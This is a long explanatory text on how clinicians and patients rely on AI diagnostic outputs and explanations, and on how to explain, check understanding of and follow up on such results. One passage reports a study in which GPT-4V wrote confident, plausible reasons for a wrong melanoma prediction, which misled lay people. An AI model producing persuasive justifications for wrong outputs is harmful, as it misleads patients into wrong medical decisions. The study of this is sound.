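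A doctor can make the same mistake as an AI without deferring to it. In the simulated consultations of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When the AI's suggestions were hidden from physicians, their diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Some cases probably mislead both doctors and AI. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

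Most of the experiments below test whether people act on wrong advice, so they offer little evidence about what people miss when a program gives none.

### Lay people and the persuasive explanation

An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* suggests that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice, even though they can judge the reasons for themselves. The figures here come from the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

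The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged every photograph both with and without an AI's prediction, which was right for 10 of the 12. Participants also saw one of four kinds of supporting information.

| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
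|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map of the areas that influenced it | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A language model's written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations raised accuracy the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, but only because the AI was usually right. The 7.7 points are roughly the average of a 13.4-point gain in each of the ten cases the AI got right and a 21.1-point loss in each of the two it got wrong. If the same effects held for an AI that was right half the time, written explanations would lower accuracy by about 4 points and bare predictions by about 3.

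The explanations had this effect partly because of how the researchers produced them. An image classifier made each prediction, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it, whether or not the prediction was right. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, and such asymmetry is a standard warning sign. A dermatologist could look at the mole and disagree, but someone who has just learned what asymmetry means will probably look for it and find some.

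People also failed to notice poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, low-quality written explanations still improved lay people's answers more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The extra harm from written explanations is less certain than the table suggests. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, and the comparison with the prediction alone was only modestly significant (p = 0.035). GPT-4V's instructions may also have encouraged a confident tone, and newer models may write differently.

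### How well physicians resist

The same study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation came with its answer. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead researcher, Orson Xu, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people can treat it as part of the evidence.

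That is plausible, but physicians who are right about one time in nine have few correct answers to lose, so their steady accuracy is weak evidence of resistance. A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and were more likely to be deferential. But the researchers called people deferential if they were correct only when the AI was correct, which also describes a physician who ignored the AI and was mistaken. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with.

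Another experiment measured resistance more directly, by counting how often physicians gave up a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test of CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then read CORA's answer and judged whether each cited source supported it, and they could change their own answer.

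Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating it saw support in at least one citation, and on 65.8% of the others. Because citations are useful evidence on average, a misleading one is dangerous. Before repeating a cited claim to a patient, an explainer should open the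 source and check that it covers patients like this one.

### When explanations help specialists

Explanations can also make specialists more accurate. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

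Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses. The list was risky because radiologists accepted its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, compared with 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% for the plain diagnosis. A list of five may look complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses.

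Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list format, since radiologists followed wrong advice as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. Part of the benefit came from the AI's own accuracy, which was 80% with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a plain diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, though it remained significant under a different adjustment for the AI's accuracy.

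Other studies of specialists also give mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate when an AI explained its prediction in terms they use themselves, although 20 of them did worse. In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) describes a study, led by Sarah Jabbour, of 457 clinicians. Systematically biased AI predictions cut their accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing them which areas of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Highlighting an area doesn't show what the model concluded from it, so a clinician has little to check.

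### Why preference and stated trust are poor guides

Asking people which explanation they like best won't show which one helps them decide correctly. The radiologists rated all three kinds of AI support about equally helpful, even though their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points depending on which kind they used.

People's preferences among explanations often depend on form. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested members of the public and medical students, and found that a preference for text over charts seemed to account for much of the difference in their trust and in how well they felt they understood. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people standing in for patients were more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. Such preferences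 can help an explainer choose between equally sound explanations, but they don't show whether an explanation is sound.

A background in AI doesn't prevent overtrust. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people with and without such a background watched three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in words, one only described its actions, and one displayed the numbers that determined its actions. Both groups placed unwarranted trust in the numbers, and the group with a background in AI was more inclined to do so.

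People's stated trust does not reliably predict what they do, either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses reported trusting wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In the experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more of it, whatever they thought of AI. A nurse who says "I don't really trust these programs" may therefore follow them as often as anyone else.

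### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

A common recommendation is for professionals to write down their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's, so that the AI's answer doesn't become the starting point for their thinking.

The evidence for having people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's prediction is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge each image before or after seeing the prediction. Seeing the prediction first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points when a language model explained the prediction. But after everyone had judged each image both with and without the AI, the order made no difference to accuracy in either group.

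People who have committed to an answer can still be swayed by advice, even when it is wrong. The physicians who used CORA recorded their own answers first. Of these, 48 were right when CORA was wrong, and the physicians gave up 17 of them. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), lay participants chose how to invest a pension and then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation, assigned at random. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final choices.

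Delaying the AI's suggestion may also make it less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a theory, but barely helped afterwards. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a conflicting result. Clinicians in that study made their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

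When time allows, it is still worth recording a judgment before seeing the program's output. If a doctor wrote "harmless" and changed it to "suspicious" after seeing the output, a colleague can ask what the doctor noticed on the second look. If the answer is "nothing, but the program flagged it", the new diagnosis comes from the program, and the patient should be told that. In Cynthia's case, a colleague who hasn't seen the score would have to make the first judgment.

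### Giving reasons against the output

After reading the output, the explainer can write down the best reason to think it is wrong. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. Ehsan and colleagues recommend a broader group of techniques that interrupt quick judgments and make people think deliberately.

Explainers can easily skip this step when the program agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), by contrast, people who trusted an AI fact-checker less were more likely to use the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that prompting people to doubt an AI would make them check it.

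*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment on wording in which people classified images of cells with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some heard that it was right 80% of the time, others that it was wrong 20% of the time, and others heard neither. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had heard the error rate made mistakes 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had heard the accuracy rate and 29% for those who had heard neither. The wording did not appear to affect how well people did when the AI was right.

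Because the two statements describe the same record, this is a useful framing effect. An explainer can state both the success rate and the error rate: "The program is right about 80 of every 100 images like this and wrong about 20. What might make yours one of the 20?" The explainer should answer this question before asking a patient, who may not know.

### Withholding explanations that nobody can check

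The skin study suggests that lay people are sometimes safer with a prediction alone than with a fluent explanation. Persuasive reasons can create unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong, a danger that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox".

But leaving out the explanation can also lead to mistakes. In the skin study, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points more than a bare prediction when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points more when the AI was wrong. At those rates, written explanations help lay people overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and many medical programs do better than that. However, this calculation counts every mistake equally, and a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

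When a professional is present, they can replace the program's persuasive explanation with reasons that the patient can check: "The program rates this mole as suspicious. I'm more concerned about the edge, which has changed since the photo we took last year. Here are the two photos." If the patient asks whether the program gave reasons, the professional should show them and add that nobody can tell whether they led to the rating.

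Withholding reasons makes less sense when the listener is a specialist who can test each step against the case. The radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, though the evidence about why is unclear.

### Showing disagreement

Disagreement gives a listener a reason to look more closely. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that researchers who study human advice often introduce a second adviser so that people can compare views. A doctor and a program can serve the same purpose if their conclusions are reached independently and the patient hears both. If the doctor reconciles the two before speaking to the patient, the patient hears only a single confident opinion.

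This openness can hurt professionals, because patients may have less confidence in a doctor whom an AI contradicts, as the experiment with Dr. Alex suggested. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. In its experiment, 157 participants played students planning their courses with an adviser. Some saw the adviser overlook an invalid course choice, which an AI or the adviser then corrected. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again.

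When the AI caught the adviser's mistake, people did not trust the AI more. The correction also did not significantly reduce the loss of trust in the adviser, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Professionals who worry about looking incompetent therefore have a motive to hide such corrections, so clinics should require staff to disclose any that affect the patient's decision.

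### Trusting too little

Undertrust, which means relying on a model less than its reliability warrants, can harm patients as much as overtrust. In 171 cases, the physicians who used CORA were initially wrong and CORA was right. They ended up with the right answer in 110 of these cases and the wrong one in the other 61. Those 61 missed corrections outnumber the 23 right answers the physicians gave up, although the consequences of each mistake could be very different.

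The clinicians in the ear study made a similar mistake by relying too little on the AI. When it disagreed with them, they accepted its diagnosis 395 times and were right in 95.9% of those cases. They rejected it 104 times and were right in only 31.7%. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists may also have relied on it too little.

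People who ignore a good AI program on principle can make many more mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. They were right 91.7% of the time with it and 83.2% without it, a difference of between 8 and 9 mistakes in every 100 diagnoses.

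Some groups can rely on AI too much and others too little. The nurses mentioned above accepted half of the wrong recommendations, while a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, cited in the same paper, found that they relied little on AI overall. Before trying to correct either error, a clinic should therefore count how often staff abandon a right answer for the program's wrong one and how often they keep a wrong answer when the program is right. A measure that reduces the first error but increases the second by more may leave patients worse off.

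Listeners can also trust a result too little. In the worked example, a flagged person who remembers only that most flagged people are healthy might skip the blood test.

### When one person passes the advice on to another

Few studies test what happens when a professional relays an AI's advice to someone else. The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest, but its AI was always right when it intervened, so the experiment could not test whether participants would accept an AI's mistake when a human adviser relayed it. Kim and colleagues infer that people still hold the adviser responsible, although they measured trust rather than blame.

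Other experiments measure whose advice people intend to follow, but not whether they would notice a mistake in it. Soellner and Koenigstorfer (2021), in *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence*, asked 452 Americans to imagine a treatment recommendation for skin cancer from a physician, a physician using AI, or an AI alone. A direct test would give professionals some correct and some incorrect AI outputs, have them explain these to real listeners, and count the listeners' wrong decisions.

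Without such a test, the separate findings allow only a limited conclusion. The experiment with CORA shows that professionals stop many wrong outputs but not all. Patients say they would follow a doctor over an AI, and some read information less critically when it comes from a professional. So a mistake that a professional misses and passes on is probably harder for the patient to catch than the same mistake shown on a screen.

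Patients may not be safer reading the program's output without a doctor. Suppose the program gives 100 wrong outputs, a doctor stops 65 of them, and patients accept the other 35. The doctor has helped if patients would have accepted more than 35 on their own, but has made things worse if the AI label would have made them cautious enough to accept only 25. Nobody has measured how many wrong outputs patients accept with and without a doctor, using the same outputs.

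Explainers can still help the listener catch mistakes they missed by saying what they have not checked. Cynthia's nurse might say, "I haven't been able to check your older records, so please tell me if anything I've said doesn't fit."

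## Checking what the listener understood and following up

Cynthia can point out a mistake only if she has understood what the nurse told her, and the nurse can't tell from a nod whether she has. Even genetic counselors, who have more time and training for explaining than most people who have to do it, often leave people with a wrong idea of their risk.

### How far counseling corrects people's estimates

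Smerecnik and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that compared people's idea of their own genetic risk with the figure their counselor gave them. On average, 42% of people estimated their risk accurately before counseling and 58% did afterwards. After counseling, 25% still overestimated their risk and 19.5% underestimated it.

These averages are inconsistent. The last three total more than 100%, and the review reports an average gain of about 25 percentage points, although 58 is only 16 more than 42. According to a footnote, each figure is a separate mean of the raw data, and such means need not be consistent. They can be inconsistent when they come from different studies, but means from the same studies would agree. The reported gains range from 2 to 55 points, yet the review's table includes a study in which 54% of people were accurate both before counseling and a year later. The average gain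 therefore seems to leave out studies that found no gain, so 16 points is the safer estimate.

The studies also defined accuracy differently. One accepted any answer within two categories of the right one on a six-point scale, and 81% of its participants met that standard before counseling. Another required the correct odds, which 7% gave before counseling and 68% gave three months later. In every study, "accurate" meant close to the counselor's calculated estimate, which could be wrong.

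It is also hard to tell what the counselors did, because four studies did not describe the sessions and more than half mentioned no protocol, script or recording. What counselors say probably matters. In one study they gave no personal risk figure, and people's average estimate of their own risk stayed at 52%.

Improvements can also fade. In one of the reviewed studies, 17% of 86 people were accurate before counseling, 54% just after it and 28% a year later. Watson, Lloyd and colleagues (1999), in *The impact of genetic counselling on risk perception and mental health*, found a similar pattern among 282 London women with a family history of breast cancer. The share who gave the correct odds rose from 9% to 31%, then fell to 17% after a year. But even before counseling, women who couldn't give the correct odds tended to give answers that matched their calculated risk when asked only how they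 compared with the average woman.

Evans, Blair and colleagues (1994), in *The impact of genetic counselling on risk perception in women*, studied a similar clinic in Manchester. Of 308 new patients, 11% correctly picked their own odds from a list, compared with 41% of 200 women who returned at least a year after counseling. Most of the returning women were not among the 308, but the 78 who answered both times improved about as much, from 6 correct answers to 30.

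Counseling in Manchester corrected overestimates much better than underestimates. The share of women who overestimated their risk by more than half fell from 23% to 5%, while the share who underestimated it by more than half rose from 25% to 29%. Cull, Anderson and colleagues (1999), in *The impact of genetic counselling about breast cancer risk*, found the same difference in Edinburgh. Right after counseling, 60 of the 132 women who had put their risk at half the counselor's figure or less still did so, compared with 12 of the 49 who had put it at double or more. Of 182 women whose first estimate had been close, 46 were wrong by at least a factor of two afterwards. An explainer who checks only the anxious listeners will miss many people who are mistaken.

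### Newer evidence

The evidence in recent reviews is no stronger. Culver, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evidence review and meta-analysis of outcomes associated with cancer genetic counseling*, found that counseling before a test increased knowledge and reduced worry, but they rated all the evidence as low or very low certainty. They found no eligible study of counseling after a test, which is most like explaining an AI output. According to *Call to action for genetic counseling research in hereditary cancer*, gaps like these kept the counselors' professional society from completing an evidence-based guideline.

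*The efficacy of genetic counseling for familial colorectal cancer* (Ciucă, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 studies and found a small average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations across outcomes such as knowledge, anxiety and screening. For people with uncertain or uninformative results, the improvement was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. All but one of the studies compared people before and after counseling, so something other than counseling may have caused part of the improvement.

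*Knowledge of cancer genetics and attitudes about genetic counseling and testing* (Katz, Schnell and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a large randomized trial. The trial assigned 866 Ohio women at raised risk of breast cancer either to usual counseling or to a set of short videos, direct access to a genetic test, and then a session built around the woman's own questions. Afterwards, 88.4% of the women in the second group gave a risk within 10 percentage points of the calculated one, compared with 78.8% of those who had usual counseling. That margin is generous, since a woman whose risk was 25% could answer anything from 15% to 35%. Most participants had college degrees, and more than a quarter did not complete the second survey. The trial also can't show whether the videos or the patient-led session caused the difference.

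The same women found uncertain results much harder to understand. Only 16% knew at the start that a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is unlikely to change recommendations for screening or prevention, and about 41% in each group knew it afterwards.

### Why people keep a wrong estimate

People can remember the right figure and still not believe that it applies to them. In *A counselee-oriented perspective on risk-communication in genetic-counseling*, Vos, Stiggelbout and colleagues (2011) looked for reasons among 248 Dutch women with breast or ovarian cancer, three months after their BRCA results. Women whose own view differed more from the counselor's figure tended to have a greater unmet need for certainty about whether the cancer was hereditary (a correlation of 0.55). They also tended to be less optimistic and to wonder more often how long they had to live. Once the researchers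 accounted for such personal factors, how the counselor had presented the information no longer predicted accuracy.

Vos and colleagues conclude that information affects people's idea of their risk only through its personal meaning. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they measured the personal factors and the risk estimates in the same questionnaire. A woman's misunderstanding of her risk could have caused her uncertainty, rather than resulting from her need for certainty. Still, their review of earlier research describes several plausible ways people can keep a wrong estimate after hearing a correct explanation.

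Some people have their own theory of inheritance. A woman who looks like her mother may assume that she has also inherited her mother's cancer, and the counselor's figure won't change her mind unless they discuss that belief. Others have watched several relatives fall ill, and those vivid memories make the disease seem likely. In London, the women who overestimated their risk were also more distressed about cancer than the others, before counseling and a year later, although it isn't clear whether the distress or the overestimate came first.

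People also turn probabilities into a yes or a no. Vos and colleagues describe patients who ask themselves whether or not they are a potential cancer patient. This is understandable, because a person flagged in the worked example either has the disease or doesn't. But she may round "8 in 100" up to "I have it" or down to "I'm fine".

Sometimes the listener has a good reason to disagree with the program. If Cynthia thinks 32% is too low because she had an episode of depression that isn't in her chart, her estimate may be better than the program's. So when a listener's estimate differs from the program's, the explainer should ask why before correcting the listener.

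### Teach-back and what it misses

People usually check understanding by asking whether the listener has any questions. This is a poor check because people who have misunderstood may not know there is anything to ask. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, mostly by asking if they had questions. An earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found that in nearly 83% of them, nobody confirmed the participant's understanding.

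Teach-back is a better check, in which the explainer asks listeners to say in their own words what they were told, corrects mistakes, and asks again until the answer is right. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends opening with a statement that makes it clear the explanation is being tested, not the patient. A nurse might say, "I've given you a lot of information, and I want to make sure I explained it clearly." Genetic counselors already use the method. In *Development of a Communication Protocol for Telephone Disclosure of Genetic Test Results*, the counselor pauses during the call to ask about questions and feelings, and at the end the patient describes the results and what they mean for her.

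Evidence that teach-back improves knowledge is mixed. In the pilot randomized trial *‘Teach-back’ is a simple communication tool that improves disease knowledge*, people with chronic hepatitis B knew and remembered more about their disease after teach-back. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) also describes it as improving patients' knowledge and their ability to care for themselves. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a newer meta-analysis of studies in adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge. Patients did become more confident and follow health advice better, though the certainty of this evidence was low to very low. Part of the problem is that researchers call different procedures "teach-back". All of this research concerns ordinary medical information, not AI outputs.

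How well people understand a consultation may not predict what they do later. *Counselees’ Expressed Level of Understanding of the Risk Estimate and Surveillance Recommendation* analyzed videotaped breast cancer counseling in Utrecht. How well women seemed to understand was not associated with whether they followed the screening advice over the next year.

Teach-back is still worth a minute or two, because it can expose a serious mistake while there is time to correct it. The patient who thought a score of 100 was a passing grade would have revealed this at once if asked to explain the score.

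But teach-back tests what people can repeat, which may differ from what they believe. Many of the Dutch women with a VUS could say that its effect was unknown and still thought it was harmful. The explainer therefore also needs to ask what the result means to the listener. Smerecnik and colleagues recommend giving the patient the number, then asking what it means to her and using her answer to start a discussion.

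If the listener says she is unsure, the explainer should find out what she is unsure about before adding facts. "I don't know what to make of this" could mean that she doesn't follow the number, doubts the program, or is wondering whether to tell her children. One question is usually enough, and if she wants facts, the explainer can then give her the right ones. This practical benefit is the reason to ask first, since the Dutch video experiment found no general advantage in exploring feelings over giving information.

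The last step is to connect the result with a choice. A listener may understand that 8 in 100 flagged people are sick without realizing she has a decision to make. The explainer should set out the options, including doing nothing for now, and ask what matters to her in choosing between them. Any recommendation should also come at this step.

### A conversation about the worked example

Suppose a doctor has just given a flagged woman the explanation suggested earlier, including the 8 in 100 figure and the offer of a blood test.

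The doctor says, "I want to check that I explained that clearly. How would you describe the result to your husband tonight?" The woman answers, "I'd tell him I've got it, but you've caught it early."

The doctor asks, "What makes you think you have it?" rather than repeating the figures. The patient says, "My mother had a test like this, and it turned out she did." Remembering this makes the disease seem certain to her. The doctor may also need to know about her mother's diagnosis, because if the disease runs in families, 8 in 100 could be too low for her.

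The doctor says, "I'm glad you told me. If your mother had this disease, your chance may be higher than 8 in 100, and I can't tell you by how much. But most people with this result don't have it, and we won't know whether you do until we've done the blood test. What would you tell your husband now?" This time she says, "The computer picked me out. I'm probably all right, but I need a blood test to be sure."

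The patient hasn't repeated any numbers, but she has understood what she needs for this decision. The doctor then asks, "What does it mean to you to be waiting for that?" She says her daughter is getting married on Saturday and she doesn't want to know before then. A few days' delay is safe in this case, so they book the test for Monday.

If the doctor had asked the patient only whether she had questions, she could have gone home believing she was ill, and the doctor would not have learned about her mother. Nobody has tested this conversation as a whole, and a real conversation will often take more than two attempts.

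### What to put in writing

A written summary is the best-supported way to help people remember a figure, though the evidence is old and not randomized. In Manchester, 46% of the women whose follow-up letter stated their risk gave the correct figure at least a year later, compared with 15% of the 33 women who had received no letter or one without clear figures. The clinic had seen most of those 33 before detailed letters became standard, so they may also have had more time to forget or seen less experienced counselors.

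A written summary doesn't guarantee that patients understand their risk. In *Risk perception after genetic counseling in patients with increased risk of cancer*, Rantala, Platten and colleagues (2009) followed patients at a Stockholm clinic that gave everyone such a summary. Those whose cancer risk was no higher than the general population's lowered their average estimate of that risk from 69% to 39%, which was still almost four times too high.

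The summary should use the same words and numbers as the conversation, since a new term such as "abnormal" could undo the explanation. Details are what people lose first. Jacobs and colleagues describe a study in which 75% of breast cancer patients recalled their genetic test result five years after counseling, but no more than 30% accurately recalled the risks that went with it. For a typical flagged person in the worked example, the summary could read:

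> On December 4, a computer program (version 2.1) flagged you for a follow-up test. Of every 100 people it flags here, about 8 have the disease and about 92 don't. The flag is not a diagnosis. You decided to have a blood test on December 7, and Dr. Lee will phone you with the result by December 10. If we learn later that the program was wrong about you, we will contact you. Please tell us if your phone number changes.

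If the clinic can't keep the promise to contact the patient, it should leave that promise out. The version number means little to her, but the clinic will need it if the maker finds a fault.

### What happens when patients tell their relatives

The woman in the conversation will explain her result to her husband without the doctor's help. A patient with a harmful genetic variant usually has to tell parents, siblings and children as well, because it may also affect them.

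Vos, Menko and colleagues (2011), in *A whisper-game perspective on the family communication of DNA-test results*, compared this to the children's game in which a whispered word changes as it passes down a line. They asked 25 Dutch patients and 70 of their relatives what they remembered of a BRCA result and how they interpreted it. They then calculated the average correlation between one step and the next, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

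| Step | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| What the counselor said and what the patient recalled | 0.40 |
| What the patient recalled and how she interpreted it | 0.30 |
| The patient's interpretation and what the relative recalled | 0.08 |
| What the relative recalled and how the relative interpreted it | 0.25 |

The largest loss occurred between the patient and the relative, and both groups misinterpreted a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) most often. The exact figures are unreliable because the sample was small and some patients had received their results up to ten years earlier. The correlation between the counselor's message and the relative's interpretation, 0.15, was also higher than the correlation at one of the steps between them. The researchers did not record what patients told their relatives, so they can't tell whether patients left things out or relatives misheard.

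In a larger American survey, *Communicating genetic test results within the family*, Daly, Montgomery and colleagues (2016) telephoned 561 close relatives of patients, with the patients' permission. Only 322 of the relatives (57%) could state the right result. Another 22% said that nobody had told them, including 41% of brothers and 7% of daughters, and others had forgotten what they heard. Of those who remembered hearing a result, 82% reported it correctly.

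Relatives who knew the result did not always understand what it implied for them. The share who thought their own cancer risk was above average fell from 74% before they heard the result to 53% afterwards. It fell even when the patient's result was informative, though this group was small and the drop could be due to chance. Many relatives may have taken an inconclusive result as good news, although their family history was unchanged.

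These misunderstandings can affect medical decisions. Vos, Jansen and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Family communication matters* that relatives seemed to base poorly informed decisions on perceptions unrelated to what the patient had told them.

Even with coaching, many patients do not tell all their relatives about a genetic risk. *Proband-mediated interventions to increase disclosure of genetic risk in families* describes a trial in which 54% of patients who received extra help told all their relatives, compared with 52.7% of patients who received no extra help. In *Cascade Testing for Hereditary Cancer Syndromes*, Frey, Ahsan and colleagues (2022) examine having the clinic contact relatives itself instead of leaving it to patients, which is the current practice. The clinic would need the patient's permission and would have to respect the wishes of relatives who don't want to know.

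A simpler step is to write a summary that the patient can pass on. It should include whether the result affects anyone else, because relatives can't be expected to work that out. Most AI outputs describe only one person, so the summary for the flagged woman could add, "This result does not show whether your relatives have the disease." If the blood test is positive and the disease is hereditary, her relatives will need a different letter.

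### When a result changes later

A correct explanation can become outdated. Laboratories reclassify a VUS when new evidence shows whether it is harmful, for example when they find it in many healthy people or see that it occurs together with cancer in several families. *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing* (Mersch et al., 2018) reported that one large American laboratory had reclassified 7.7% of the distinct uncertain variants it had found. Because some of these variants were common, the change affected about a quarter of all the VUS results the laboratory had given to patients. About nine in ten reclassified results turn out to be harmless, but most of the others are harmful or probably harmful.

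After reclassifying a variant, the laboratory normally sends a new report to the clinician who ordered the test, and the clinician has to find the patient. Professional bodies in the United States and Europe describe recontacting patients as a responsibility that laboratories, clinicians and patients share, but each party may assume that another will act. Patients also become hard to reach. When Vos, Menko and colleagues tried to find 89 people tested over the previous decade, they could not contact 44, mainly because they had died, were too ill or had moved. Not knowing that results can change is a smaller obstacle, at least among the well-educated women in the trial by Katz and colleagues. After counseling, 94% of them knew that new information could change the meaning of a result.

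AI models raise a similar problem when their makers update them or discover a fault. The maker may know about the fault but not which patients it affected, while the hospital knows the patients but may never hear about the fault. A duty to recontact would therefore have to begin with an agreement that the maker will notify the hospital. The hospital would also need to keep:

- the version of the model, the cutoff and the date;
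- the image or data that the model used, so that staff can run it again;
- what the explainer told the patient and what the patient decided;
- current contact details, and the name of the person responsible for making the calls.

The hospital shouldn't call everyone whose score changes, because a person whose score moved slightly without crossing the cutoff usually has nothing new to decide. In the worked example, the old version flagged 108 people and missed one sick person among the other 892. Suppose a new version flags 20 of those 892, including the sick person. The hospital should call these 20, because 1 in 20 of them has the disease and they all left thinking the program had found nothing.

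Suppose the new version also stops flagging 50 of the original 108. Those who have already had the blood test can rely on its result. Those still waiting for it should not cancel until the hospital knows how often the new version misses sick people. A laboratory reclassifies a variant because of new evidence about that variant, but a software update can make a model better for most patients and worse for some. The hospital should therefore check the new version on patients whose outcomes it knows before telling anyone that the old result was wrong.

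Timing also matters more here than in genetics. A person carries the same inherited variant for life, so a new classification can still be useful ten years later. Cynthia's score predicts depression after one birth. If the maker finds that the program scored some women too low, the clinic should call those who are still pregnant or have recently given birth. A recalculated score would be little use to a woman whose child is starting school, though she may still deserve to know about the mistake if it harmed her.

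A hospital can follow up with patients even when it has no new result to give them. If the maker of an AI system learns that a version failed on images from one type of scanner and hasn't fixed it yet, the hospital can tell the affected patients that they shouldn't rely on the earlier result and offer them another test.

A doctor calling one of the 20 newly flagged people could say, "In June we told you that the program hadn't flagged you. Its maker has since updated it, and the new version has flagged you. I don't know why the answer changed. About 1 in 20 people in your position have the disease, so I recommend a blood test this week. Before we book it, could you tell me what you've understood, so I can check that I've explained it properly?"

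## Training explainers, and choosing between a person and software

A doctor who calls a newly flagged patient has a few minutes to interpret the result, explain it and notice any misunderstanding. Genetic counselors learn these skills in a master's degree. Few of the nurses and doctors who explain AI outputs have had comparable training.

### How genetic counselors qualify

The Accreditation Council for Genetic Counseling (ACGC) approves master's programs in the United States and Canada, and only their graduates may take the American certification exam. ACGC's *Practice-Based Competencies for Genetic Counselors* (2023) lists seven areas that new counselors must master: genetics, risk assessment, counseling, communication, research, healthcare systems and professional identity. Risk assessment includes calculating with Bayes' rule, and communication includes explaining probabilities in a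 way that suits the client's "risk perception and numeracy".

ACGC's *Standards of Accreditation for Graduate Programs in Genetic Counseling* (2026), which existing programs must meet by August 2027, requires each student to take an active part in at least 50 supervised cases across at least three specialties. At least 40 of those cases must involve real patients, not actors or research volunteers. A certified counselor directly supervises beginners at all times and gives them more independence as they demonstrate each skill. At least three months before the program ends, its faculty formally judge whether the student is ready to graduate.

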